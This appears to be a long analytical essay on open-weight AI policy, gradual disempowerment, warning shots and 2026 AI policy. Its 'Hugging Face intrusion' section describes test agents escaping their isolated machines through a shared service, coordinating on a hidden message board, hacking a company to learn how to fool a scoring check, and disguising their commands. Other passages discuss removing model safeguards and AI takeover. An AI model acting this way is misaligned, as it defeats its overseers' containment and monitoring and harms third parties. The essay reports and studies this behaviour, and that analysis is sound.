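A leader that is a year ahead can finish a six-month check and still be first. If shared research cuts the lead to four months, the same check puts the leader two months behind, so it will be tempted to skip part of the check. Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China follows the same reasoning.

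Openness makes it less likely that one developer gains a monopoly on advanced AI. Bostrom therefore thinks it may make it easier to get whoever controls AI to use it for the common good, but he also thinks it may make it harder to get AI to do what its makers intend. His concern about openly shared code and science applies only partly to published weights, which disclose little about how to train a better model but still put competitive pressure on the leading developer.

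The most serious objection to using open weights as a check on concentrated power is that publishing a model's weights doesn't distribute the computing power needed to run it. Suppose a company has a million chips and a citizens' group has eight. If the company keeps its model closed and refuses to serve the group, the group can't use the model. If the company publishes the weights, the group can run the same model, but only one copy for every 125,000 the company runs.

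An eight-chip server can run about a hundred copies of an open-weight model. That may be plenty for tasks that involve a limited amount of work, such as reading a long bill, checking a ministry's accounts or preparing a lawsuit, so open weights can help people watch the powerful and defend their rights in court. In a contest, such as trading on financial markets or developing weapons, each side's result depends on what the other can do, and a company with a large data centre would nearly always win.

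Small owners could combine their resources. If 100,000 groups had eight chips each, together they would have almost as many as the company. But they would first have to agree on how to use them, and many would be renting their chips from a large cloud company. That company could cut them off too, leaving them in roughly the serf's position.

### People lose influence without any misuser

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power even if nobody stages a coup and each AI system does what its user asks. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on human work, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This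 dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. If AI does the work instead, those in charge lose that reason, and people's deliberate influence weakens as well.

Most people have money to spend because others pay for their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same or fail. People also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which leaves employers with fewer skilled workers and more reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

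Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. In a hypothetical example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. If the economy grows tenfold over the same period, total pay rises by two thirds, but people have far less say in what the economy produces. If it grows only fivefold, total pay falls by a sixth, and people could struggle to meet basic needs, especially if AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy.

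Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas spread through people and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such an idea going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic personality called Sydney. Users wrote about it online, their text ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

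States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that get most of their income from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied mainly on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. If it also had AI police that could predict and prevent protests, it would have little to fear from being unpopular.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Rich companies could also use lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people's loss of influence might become permanent and could even end in human extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan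 to prevent this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

Barak is more hopeful, at least about the economy. He thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy, because voters suffering widespread economic pain would force the government to respond. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether voters could still do this after their work has lost its value. Norway gives Barak some support, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people's work and needs them to run the country. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive one new source of income, which is a much smaller change than replacing nearly all human work.

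Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss what cheap open-weight models would change. The next few paragraphs are inference from their argument.

First, open models would make it cheaper to replace people. Suppose a clerk charges $20 to write a report. With a closed model, the same report costs $10 in tokens and $12 for a person to check it, so the company keeps the clerk. If an open model cuts the token cost to $1, the total falls from $22 to $13 and the clerk loses the work. If checking alone costs more than the clerk, even free tokens would not make the switch worthwhile.

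With open-weight models available, no single company could stop the transition from human to AI cognitive power. If only three companies sold capable models, a government could make them build human approval into certain uses, or the companies could refuse those uses themselves. Neither approach works for open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and open models would make this easier. Governments would still have some power over the organisations that use AI. A ban on AI judges would apply to courts wherever the model came from, and states already enforce labour law against millions of employers.

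Open weights would spread ownership of AI models more widely, but this would help less than it seems to, because a model that everyone can download for free earns its owner nothing. The profits would go to people who own scarce things, such as chips, power stations or land. These owners may not stay in power for long, though. The paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

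Open weights would do more to protect people's independence than to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, which would represent a person's interests in negotiations and institutions that move too fast for people. A company or ministry would find it harder to tamper with a delegate that someone runs at home than with one that person rents. The delegate could also explain laws and contracts written by other AI systems. Cheap open models would probably speed up gradual disempowerment, but leave individuals better able to look after themselves while it happened.

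### Would uncontained AGI replace humanity?

The AI Frontiers essay *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It was written after Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, and people at DeepSeek announced a similar intention.

The argument is that any AGI that is published, is stolen or escapes will soon circulate without safeguards. Somebody removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. Criminals and hostile states would then have expertise comparable to that of leading governments. The United States would gain little, because it already has excellent physicists and virologists.

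An AGI without safeguards could act on its own goals, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and copies of oneself. The essay compares such an AGI to an invasive species like the cane toad, except that the AGI could also redesign its own mind. Humans would lose their dominant position, possibly without a war, as AI took over companies, the news and most important decisions. The essay concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can definitely keep it under control.

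Good evidence supports the first step, since people quickly strip the safeguards from every popular open model. The evidence for the step to an AI with its own goals is weaker, because people who remove a model's refusals usually want it to obey them more. The comparison with cane toads is also imperfect, because toads live on whatever they find, while each copy of a model needs chips that somebody owns and pays to run.

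But copies that do useful work don't need to steal chips, because people will pay to run them. AI could then spread just as widely without escaping, even if the models were closed and obedient. Much of what the essay describes, such as lost jobs and companies run by AI, is therefore an argument against AGI in general, not specifically against publishing it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes what an AI system can do from the power it has. It argues that a system gains power only when people let it act in the world, and that people can limit its access, check its work and keep important decisions for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and have to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. More and more human work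 would consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. They also oppose keeping AI under the control of a few, which they say concentrates power and leaves society dependent on a few points that can fail.

The events of 2026 partly fit this account. Anthropic's staff do spend a lot of time checking what their agents produce, but the share of research that Claude leads there has grown much faster than the account suggests, though hospitals and courts may follow far more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues would add that people can keep control only as long as they are willing to pay for it, and competitors who supervise less will have lower costs.

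Barak notes that many economists doubt AI will create a permanent underclass. One common argument is comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still find work because better workers have limited time. Suppose that in an hour a chip can produce research worth $100 or tutoring worth $10, while a person can produce tutoring worth $8. The chip is better at tutoring too, but using it to tutor wastes $90. As long as chips are scarce, their owners will use them for research and people will keep working as tutors.

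Even guaranteed work may not pay a living wage. If chips become so plentiful that $5 buys an hour on one, and that hour provides $10 worth of tutoring, a person who provides $8 worth can charge at most $4. Abundant chips would drive wages down, while scarce chips would protect wages but leave power with their owners. Open weights don't resolve this dilemma, because they make models cheap without making chips plentiful.

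### Three measures compared

The table assesses three possible measures by their effects on misuse and on the two ways of losing power. The judgements are inferences from the evidence above, and designing a measure differently could change several of them.

| Measure | Misuse | Concentration of power | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Less, if other countries join in; old copies stay in use | Worse, because a few companies and governments decide who gets access | Perhaps slower, because replacing people costs more |
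| Delayed publication | Less, if defenders use the time | Somewhat worse, especially when progress is fast | Little change |
| Public access to computing power | Could rise, unless the operator monitors use | Better, if an independent body allocates the access | Mixed: people can do more for themselves, but companies may automate sooner |

The harm from delaying the release of open models depends on how fast AI is progressing. If open models trail the frontier by four months and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, open models can do tasks half as long as frontier models can. A further six-month delay would cut that to less than a fifth. This may be acceptable for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, but delaying all strong models would considerably widen the gap between the public and the companies during the transition.

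Public computing power most directly addresses the objection that open weights don't give people the chips to run them. By the earlier estimates, running one copy of a model day and night for each of about 340 million Americans would cost between $50 billion and $850 billion a year, depending on how efficiently a large cluster works. Most people would need far less than constant use. The government would also have to give up control over who uses the machines, or it could cut off its critics just as a company could.

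A smaller programme could start with the bodies that watch over governments. At $5 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs about $350,000 a year and can run over a hundred copies of a strong open model. A thousand such servers, shared among courts, legislatures and newspapers, would cost about $350 million a year.

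## Whether misuse incidents warn of the larger danger

In Barak's scenario, a terrorist attack frightens the American government into withdrawing AI models from general use, and a war follows. Other people hope an early fright will serve as a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but convinces people of a larger danger while they can still prevent it. If misuse of open-weight models provides one, it might make the AGI transition safer.

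Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that no such warning would come, because an AI system would very quickly go from seeming harmless to winning. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers this less likely now that AI has improved unevenly and perhaps more slowly than people feared. It adds that almost nobody is planning what to do if an ambiguous warning comes.

### Alexander's argument for waiting

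In August 2026 Scott Alexander used the idea of early warnings on Astral Codex Ten to explain why people who fear an AI takeover should not campaign against open weights. The argument goes like this:

1. Governments hate paying to prevent a disaster, but they react strongly, and sometimes too strongly, after a first harm.
2. Campaigning for prevention is therefore thankless and expensive. It is worth doing only if waiting for the first harm would be too late.
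3. Criminals and terrorists with open models will cause small harms before large ones, so governments will react in time.
4. A hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would hide its intentions until it could win. There might be no small harm to react to.
5. Political effort should go into preventing takeover, and open weights can wait.

Alexander cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face intrusion as examples of governments reacting to harm. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 is another. According to *Warning shots*, Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances before the launch but stayed complacent, whereas by 1959 the National Science Foundation's yearly budget had tripled.

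COVID is a less helpful example for Alexander's argument, which depends on governments dealing with the cause as well as reacting. Governments did react to COVID, which may have started with a laboratory leak (researchers still dispute this). But Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, note that biosecurity experts had long worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that such research was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025.

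Harm can also grow too gradually to cause a panic. Offenders have used downloadable models to make sexual images of children since at least 2023, and governments still let developers publish weights.

Alexander expects hacking to be different. He predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage, customers will sue companies over their poor security, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thinks this will happen long before hacking could make the internet unusable. Defenders with open models may also cope, in which case no ban is needed, and he thinks supporters of open weights deserve the chance to try.

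Alexander compares an attack by a hostile superintelligence to Pearl Harbor. Japan hid its plans until it thought it was ready, but it misjudged its chances, which a superintelligence would not do. Preparing could also take years of alignment research. These are good reasons not to rely on a warning from a superintelligence, but a weaker system with bad goals might well act too early and get caught. That could warn people about loss of control too, though they might not take it seriously.

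The advice to leave open weights alone rests largely on a judgement about politics. More than a hundred companies support open weights, and Alexander thinks fighting them would use up all the goodwill AI safety campaigners have and still fail. He would still support policies that hurt open weights if they are good for other reasons and their supporters admit the damage.

### If no small biological attack comes first

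Biological weapons are the hardest case for this argument. Alexander notes that most bioterrorists have been ineffective, with a median death toll of zero in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. In his example, anthrax letters kill two people instead of one, and the government responds with a sweeping ban.

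He admits an exception for bioterrorism. Attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be none between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

A rough calculation shows how likely this is. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, which leaves three years for a small attack to happen if each doubling takes four months. With one attempt every two years on average, the chance of none in that time is 22%, using the earlier formula e^(−rT). If effectiveness doubles every two months instead, there are only 18 months, and the chance is 47%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. At two attempts a year, the chance of none in 18 months falls to 5%.

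All these rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people will recognise when an attack was AI-assisted. If investigators notice AI's part in only a quarter of attacks, two attempts a year produce only one warning every two years on average, and the chance of no warning in 18 months goes back to 47%.

It could be difficult to tell whether AI played a part in an incident. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) points out that the origins of COVID and the 1918 influenza are still unsettled, and that a pathogen designed with AI might look natural. A company that hosts a closed model could search its records for the attacker's questions, if it had kept them. There may be no such records for a downloaded model, so governments could learn less from misuse of open weights than from any other kind of misuse.

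Alexander's fallback argument is that hacking alone will get people's attention. It might, but developers can respond by removing hacking skills from their models, as some Chinese companies have already tried to do, while leaving the biology skills in place.

### Open models as an early test

A stronger claim appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The claim is that open models close behind the frontier reduce the danger, because criminals will try the worst things a model can do and the world will find out early what those are. On this view, a closed model inside a laboratory may be harmless only because nobody has given it a very harmful instruction. Its abilities can grow much faster than the public's understanding of them, so governments may do far too little.

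The claim comes with a recommendation that security researchers find out how many data centres current open models could break into, and help fix them before stronger models come out. It is not a call for anyone to cause a disaster. It also comes with the concessions that open models may already be too far behind the frontier to give useful warning, and that governments will have to stop their release at some point.

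The delay is a serious problem for the claim. Suppose an open model gains an ability four months after a closed one, and criminals need another four months to do conspicuous damage with it. Closed models will then have improved for eight months before the public sees any damage. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, frontier models can by then handle tasks four times as long as the ones that caused the damage.

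Laboratories do, however, test their own models under artificial conditions and may miss what thousands of hostile users would find. Stricter testing by outsiders could reveal much of this without anyone being harmed. But a disaster frightens far more people than a test report does, which is why some people see disasters as politically useful.

### What people learn from a disaster, and who pays

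The people hurt by an early disaster have not agreed to serve as a warning. The activist Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls it callous to hope for such a disaster. Alexander accepts that tolerating hacks and deaths from anthrax sounds callous, but replies that campaigners can't win this fight in advance. That may excuse campaigners for working on other things, but it is not a reason to welcome the harm.

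Published weights also make it harder to act after a warning, because nobody can recall them. A ban imposed after the first deaths could prevent the release of the next model, at least in countries that enforce it, but it could not withdraw the model that caused the deaths. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the first model to do visible harm is fairly weak and remains so when people build better tools around it.

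Elmore's more original objection is that the cause of a disaster is not self-evident. Suppose an AI that runs intensive-care equipment decides to let several thousand patients die, to save money and reduce suffering. Each hospital reports its own deaths. One blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. The writer Gwern makes the point more generally, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so someone who thinks AI is safe can regard the same event as a minor bug.

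*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning that leads to useful action. The event has to be likely, early enough to matter, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People then have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone has to have a workable policy ready. Hacking could easily fail several of these conditions, because people get used to it and have expected it for years, and the obvious response to attacks with AI is to buy more AI for defence.

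Even a clear case of misuse could therefore leave the danger of misaligned systems unaddressed. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies argue that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had to jailbreak the model, the companies could add that a smarter one would have resisted the jailbreak. Acting on either argument would address the misuse but speed up the transition.

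The opposite can happen too. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares think that politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to stop superintelligence, if enough of them were prepared beforehand. They and Elmore conclude that people should prepare now and not count on a disaster. That seems right however politicians would respond to one, since preparation also helps if there is no warning.

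### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most important incident of 2026 involved closed models and no human misuser. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release caused most of the trouble. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

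Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But these computers shared a service for installing software. In May, during training, agents had discovered how to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the service did not understand its significance. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

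About 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login credentials that users had left exposed online and combined them with previously unknown software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

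The agents were trying to get a good score. They had already worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got them. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's investigation also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 claim that AI developers can't learn from accidents as aircraft engineers do. The company found that training had rewarded similar cheating, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. These findings are useful, but they describe when the behaviour occurs, not what happens inside the model.

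People still disagreed about what the incident warned of. OpenAI calls it a warning shot about loss of control, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* admits that the company first understood it mainly as a security problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her view that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do. A faulty reward explains the agents' behaviour well, but it offers limited reassurance, because every developer trains models with rewards and some of those will be faulty.

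### What followed

OpenAI made the most direct changes. It paused some training, locked away the research model's weights, and began monitoring the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, inside and outside the company.

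The company had been less careful before the incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the tests lacked proper monitoring. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. This is the best support from 2026 for Alexander's view of politics, although it concerns a company, not a government.

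Open-weight models had no part in the attack, but within days people were arguing about them. Some feared that such models would soon be able to do the same, and the Trump administration was already reportedly considering a ban on the leading Chinese ones. On 24 July many of the largest technology companies published a letter that opposed banning open weights and, as Willison (2026) notes, defended distillation. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia and dozens of others formed an alliance three days later to build open tools for defence, citing Hugging Face's use of an open model. Amodei said he had never supported a ban, and asked for government tests of all models above a certain level of ability, open or closed.

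On 4 August the White House exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme. The intrusion gave supporters of open weights a new argument instead of leading to a ban. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects to exemptions of this kind in legislation, arguing that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government finds out about it.

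Amodei called in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. At the end of the month, the leading American companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump, who called it morally binding. According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody should slow it down.

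Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations. The force met the companies in early December to discuss how to carry out the accord.

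In November the Justice Department announced a task force. Its founding memorandum concerns misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The administration was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Trump announced that public companies would have to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", part of an effort to improve the technology's reputation after voters showed their dislike of it in the midterm elections (The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026)).

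The table sorts these responses by the danger they address.

| Response | Open weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and monitoring | No | Yes, at one company |
| Industry letter and alliance, July | Yes, to protect them | No |
| Amodei's proposal for government tests, July | Yes, on the same terms as closed models | Possibly, depending on the tests |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Not directly | Yes, but only as a proposal |
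| White House accord, September | No special rules | Partly, through voluntary monitoring and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Not specifically | Only through the accord |
| Justice Department task force, November | Not specifically; it targets people who misuse AI | No |
| Disclosure of Chinese models, under discussion | Yes, to discourage their use | No |
| Order to say "super intelligence" | No | No |

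### What one year can show

The events of 2026 show that an incident which killed nobody can make a leading company stop some of its training, and that a president who dislikes regulation may still sign an accord within ten weeks of the company's disclosure. But the incident may not have caused the accord. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that the July debate also became more urgent because open models appeared to have taken a large step towards closing the gap with closed ones. The companies also had their own reasons to want a voluntary accord, which they may have preferred to a law.

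The government announced its response quickly, but the accord's independent board may not meet until six months after OpenAI's disclosure, and nobody has to obey it.

Alexander's main prediction about open weights remains untested, because no attack with an open model has yet killed people or clearly done billions of dollars of damage. The Vapor Panda campaign comes closest, and no ban has followed it. The Justice Department's task force was not a response to the campaign, since the memorandum is dated 13 October, four days before the campaign began.

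We can't tell from the intrusion whether a hostile superintelligence would hide. Some agents learned to disguise the commands they ran, but mostly to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Much more capable agents with a reason to avoid people's attention could behave very differently, and people might not notice them in time for the incident to serve as a warning.

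Some people drew the opposite lesson from the year's events to the one OpenAI drew. An article in Breakthrough Journal argues that all the well-known incidents happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that the debate about misaligned AI diverts attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing it. The incidents did happen in tests, but the damage was to a real company. Campaigners against AI takeover, meanwhile, fear that misuse will get all the attention, so an incident can draw attention away from either danger.

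A better comparison may come soon. OpenAI expects open models to reach abilities comparable to those its agents showed in July. The usual lag of four to seven months would put this between November 2026 and February 2027, or possibly later, because the main model was never released. If a criminal then used a downloaded model for a similar attack, people could compare how governments respond to much the same harm when the culprit is human and the model's weights are published.

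## Why some treat these as one problem and others as two

People often sort worries about AI into "near-term" and "long-term". They usually put misuse of open-weight models in the first group and the AGI transition in the second, which makes the two look like separate problems for different experts. But the labels have several meanings, and people who disagree about how to classify a danger may agree about the danger itself.

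### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up when a harm occurs, how capable the AI system that causes it is, how certain the harm is, and how extreme it is. These don't have to go together, as two kinds of misuse show: a phishing campaign, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to trick people out of their passwords, and a pandemic that someone plans with the help of an open-weight model.

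| Question | Phishing campaign | Pandemic planned with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| When does the harm occur? | Now | Possibly within a few years, with effects that last for decades |
| How able is the system? | Current open models are good enough | Probably better at laboratory advice than the models of mid-2025, but perhaps far short of AGI |
| How certain is the harm? | Criminals already do this | Uncertain, with no recorded case |
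| How extreme is the harm? | Stolen money and data, sometimes for many victims | Possibly millions of deaths |

The phishing campaign is near-term by all four measures. The pandemic is near-term by the system's ability and perhaps by date, but its uncertainty and extremity are typical of long-term worries. Even if two people agree on every entry in the table, one who cares mainly about extreme harms will group the pandemic with an AI takeover, while one who cares about what kind of system is involved will group it with phishing.

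An AI takeover used to count as long-term by all four measures, but some people now expect one soon. In *AI #194*, thezvi reports that after METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved an "intelligence explosion" to 2027 in his baseline scenario. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". thezvi thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, but he also sees a real risk in 2027. If these forecasts are even roughly right, timing is no longer a good reason to treat the two concerns separately.

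Part of the dispute is therefore about words. The rest is about whether misuse makes a disastrous transition more likely, and whether one policy can deal with both problems.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the clearest argument that the concerns are continuous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks of human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms, such as hacking, manipulation and economic disruption, compound and gradually make a society less resilient, until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

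A small model (not Kasirzadeh's) shows what this requires. Suppose that AI causes *h* units of new damage every year, and that people repair a share *r* of the existing damage. If both stay constant, the damage settles at

h / r.

Suppose attacks add 10 units of damage a year, people repair half of the existing damage each year, and society collapses if the total reaches 30. The total settles at 20. But if the damage makes repair harder, so that people repair only 30% a year, the total rises toward 33 and society collapses. Attacks still add only 10 units a year, so someone who looked at each one separately would see nothing unusual.

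The model also allows several replies to Kasirzadeh. People may get better at repair, especially if they use AI for it, and then the damage would settle at a lower level. Some harms may also leave the ability to repair intact. An attack on a bank or a power company might weaken it, but sexual images of children, terrible as they are, don't obviously make a government less able to survive the next crisis. And even a society with little damage could lose to a superintelligence, so a person who mainly fears decisive risks can accept the whole accumulative argument and still treat misuse as a separate problem.

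Accumulative risk resembles gradual disempowerment, but people could lose their influence even if nobody misused AI and no institution was damaged.

### The habit of publishing

Some people in AI safety don't much mind the open-weight models published so far. They accept that Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok taught other developers little about training better systems, and they don't think misuse of those models has been a huge problem. They object to publishing weights as a general policy, because developers who keep to it will eventually publish a model that could take over, and somebody will run it without safeguards. Since nobody knows how far away that is, they would like anyone who publishes a model near the frontier to state in advance when they will stop publishing weights and how they will decide.

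Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks nothing can make frontier open-weight models safe, gives some reason to think the habit will be hard to break. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The first analysis Mowshowitz saw came from someone who had asked Claude Fable about the bill. According to this analysis, the bill would not "kill open source" but was still awful because a regulator could change the thresholds later. If supporters of open weights oppose even the power to act later, governments may not have that power when they need it. One hasty analysis is weak evidence, though Mowshowitz describes the same quarrel over earlier bills.

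The best reply is that developers easily stop publishing weights when it suits them. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, and Alibaba has withheld its latest flagship. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and withholding dangerous models works only if every capable developer does it. That gets harder as more businesses depend on free models. In July, DoorDash, which uses several families of Chinese models, and other companies signed a letter defending open weights.

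### Frontier development as the immediate problem

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (24 November 2026), danielms argues for treating the concerns separately. The essay discloses that danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models. It argues that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors until nobody can contain one. According to danielms, current open models are not intelligent enough for this and cannot work on their own for long enough, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power for the research. The essay adds that the models inside the frontier companies are far ahead and that their lead is probably growing.

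On this view, the urgent task is to stop frontier development, which does not require banning open-weight models or data centres. danielms thinks such bans may be counterproductive. Companies won't restrain themselves, so danielms supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would force them to.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September and presented it in detail on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a way to review models. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty modelled on laws against building nuclear weapons, and companies could face what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty". The Los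 Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority. It had not left committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it.

The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would cover AGI too. It would therefore prevent most of the AGI transition in the United States.

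The bill would also affect open weights, although danielms tries to leave them out of the debate. Its definition includes any system that could easily be modified to reach the forbidden level of ability, and published weights are much easier to modify than a closed service. Casar said the bill would also ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would need permission to distribute advanced models. The new department could order a company to disable a dangerous system but could not enforce that order on thousands of private copies, so officials would have good reason to refuse permission to publish. danielms is right that one can stop frontier development without banning open weights, but this bill would probably restrict the strongest ones.

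The same thing can happen with a bill that is only about loss of control. According to Scripps News, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that ability.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), though his position is fairly close to its sponsors'. He wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, but he objects to a ban that is permanent and unilateral. The bill partly addresses this objection by directing the government to seek agreements with other countries, but the American ban would apply whether or not they agreed.

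A more serious difficulty for danielms is that a successful pause could make open weights the immediate problem. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* points out that a slowdown may make loss of control less likely inside the frontier companies but give criminals and hostile states more time with open models before much stronger AI can help stop them. If American companies paused while others continued, open-weight models could catch up to the paused frontier within months, and defenders would have no newer closed models. An international pause would avoid this if it also covered the companies that publish weights, but it would then be addressing open weights too.

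Jake Gold, a software engineer, would slow the frontier in nearly the opposite way. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Anthropic would have to publish Claude Fable's weights the day it released the model. A company that could not sell exclusive access would probably have less money for the next training run, as Dean Ball has also argued. However, the law would cut the open lag to zero for every model it covered, leaving defenders no time between public release and open availability. It would also exempt internal models, which were the source of Anthropic's speed-up, so a company could keep its best models to itself and use them for research.

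### Misuse as the real danger

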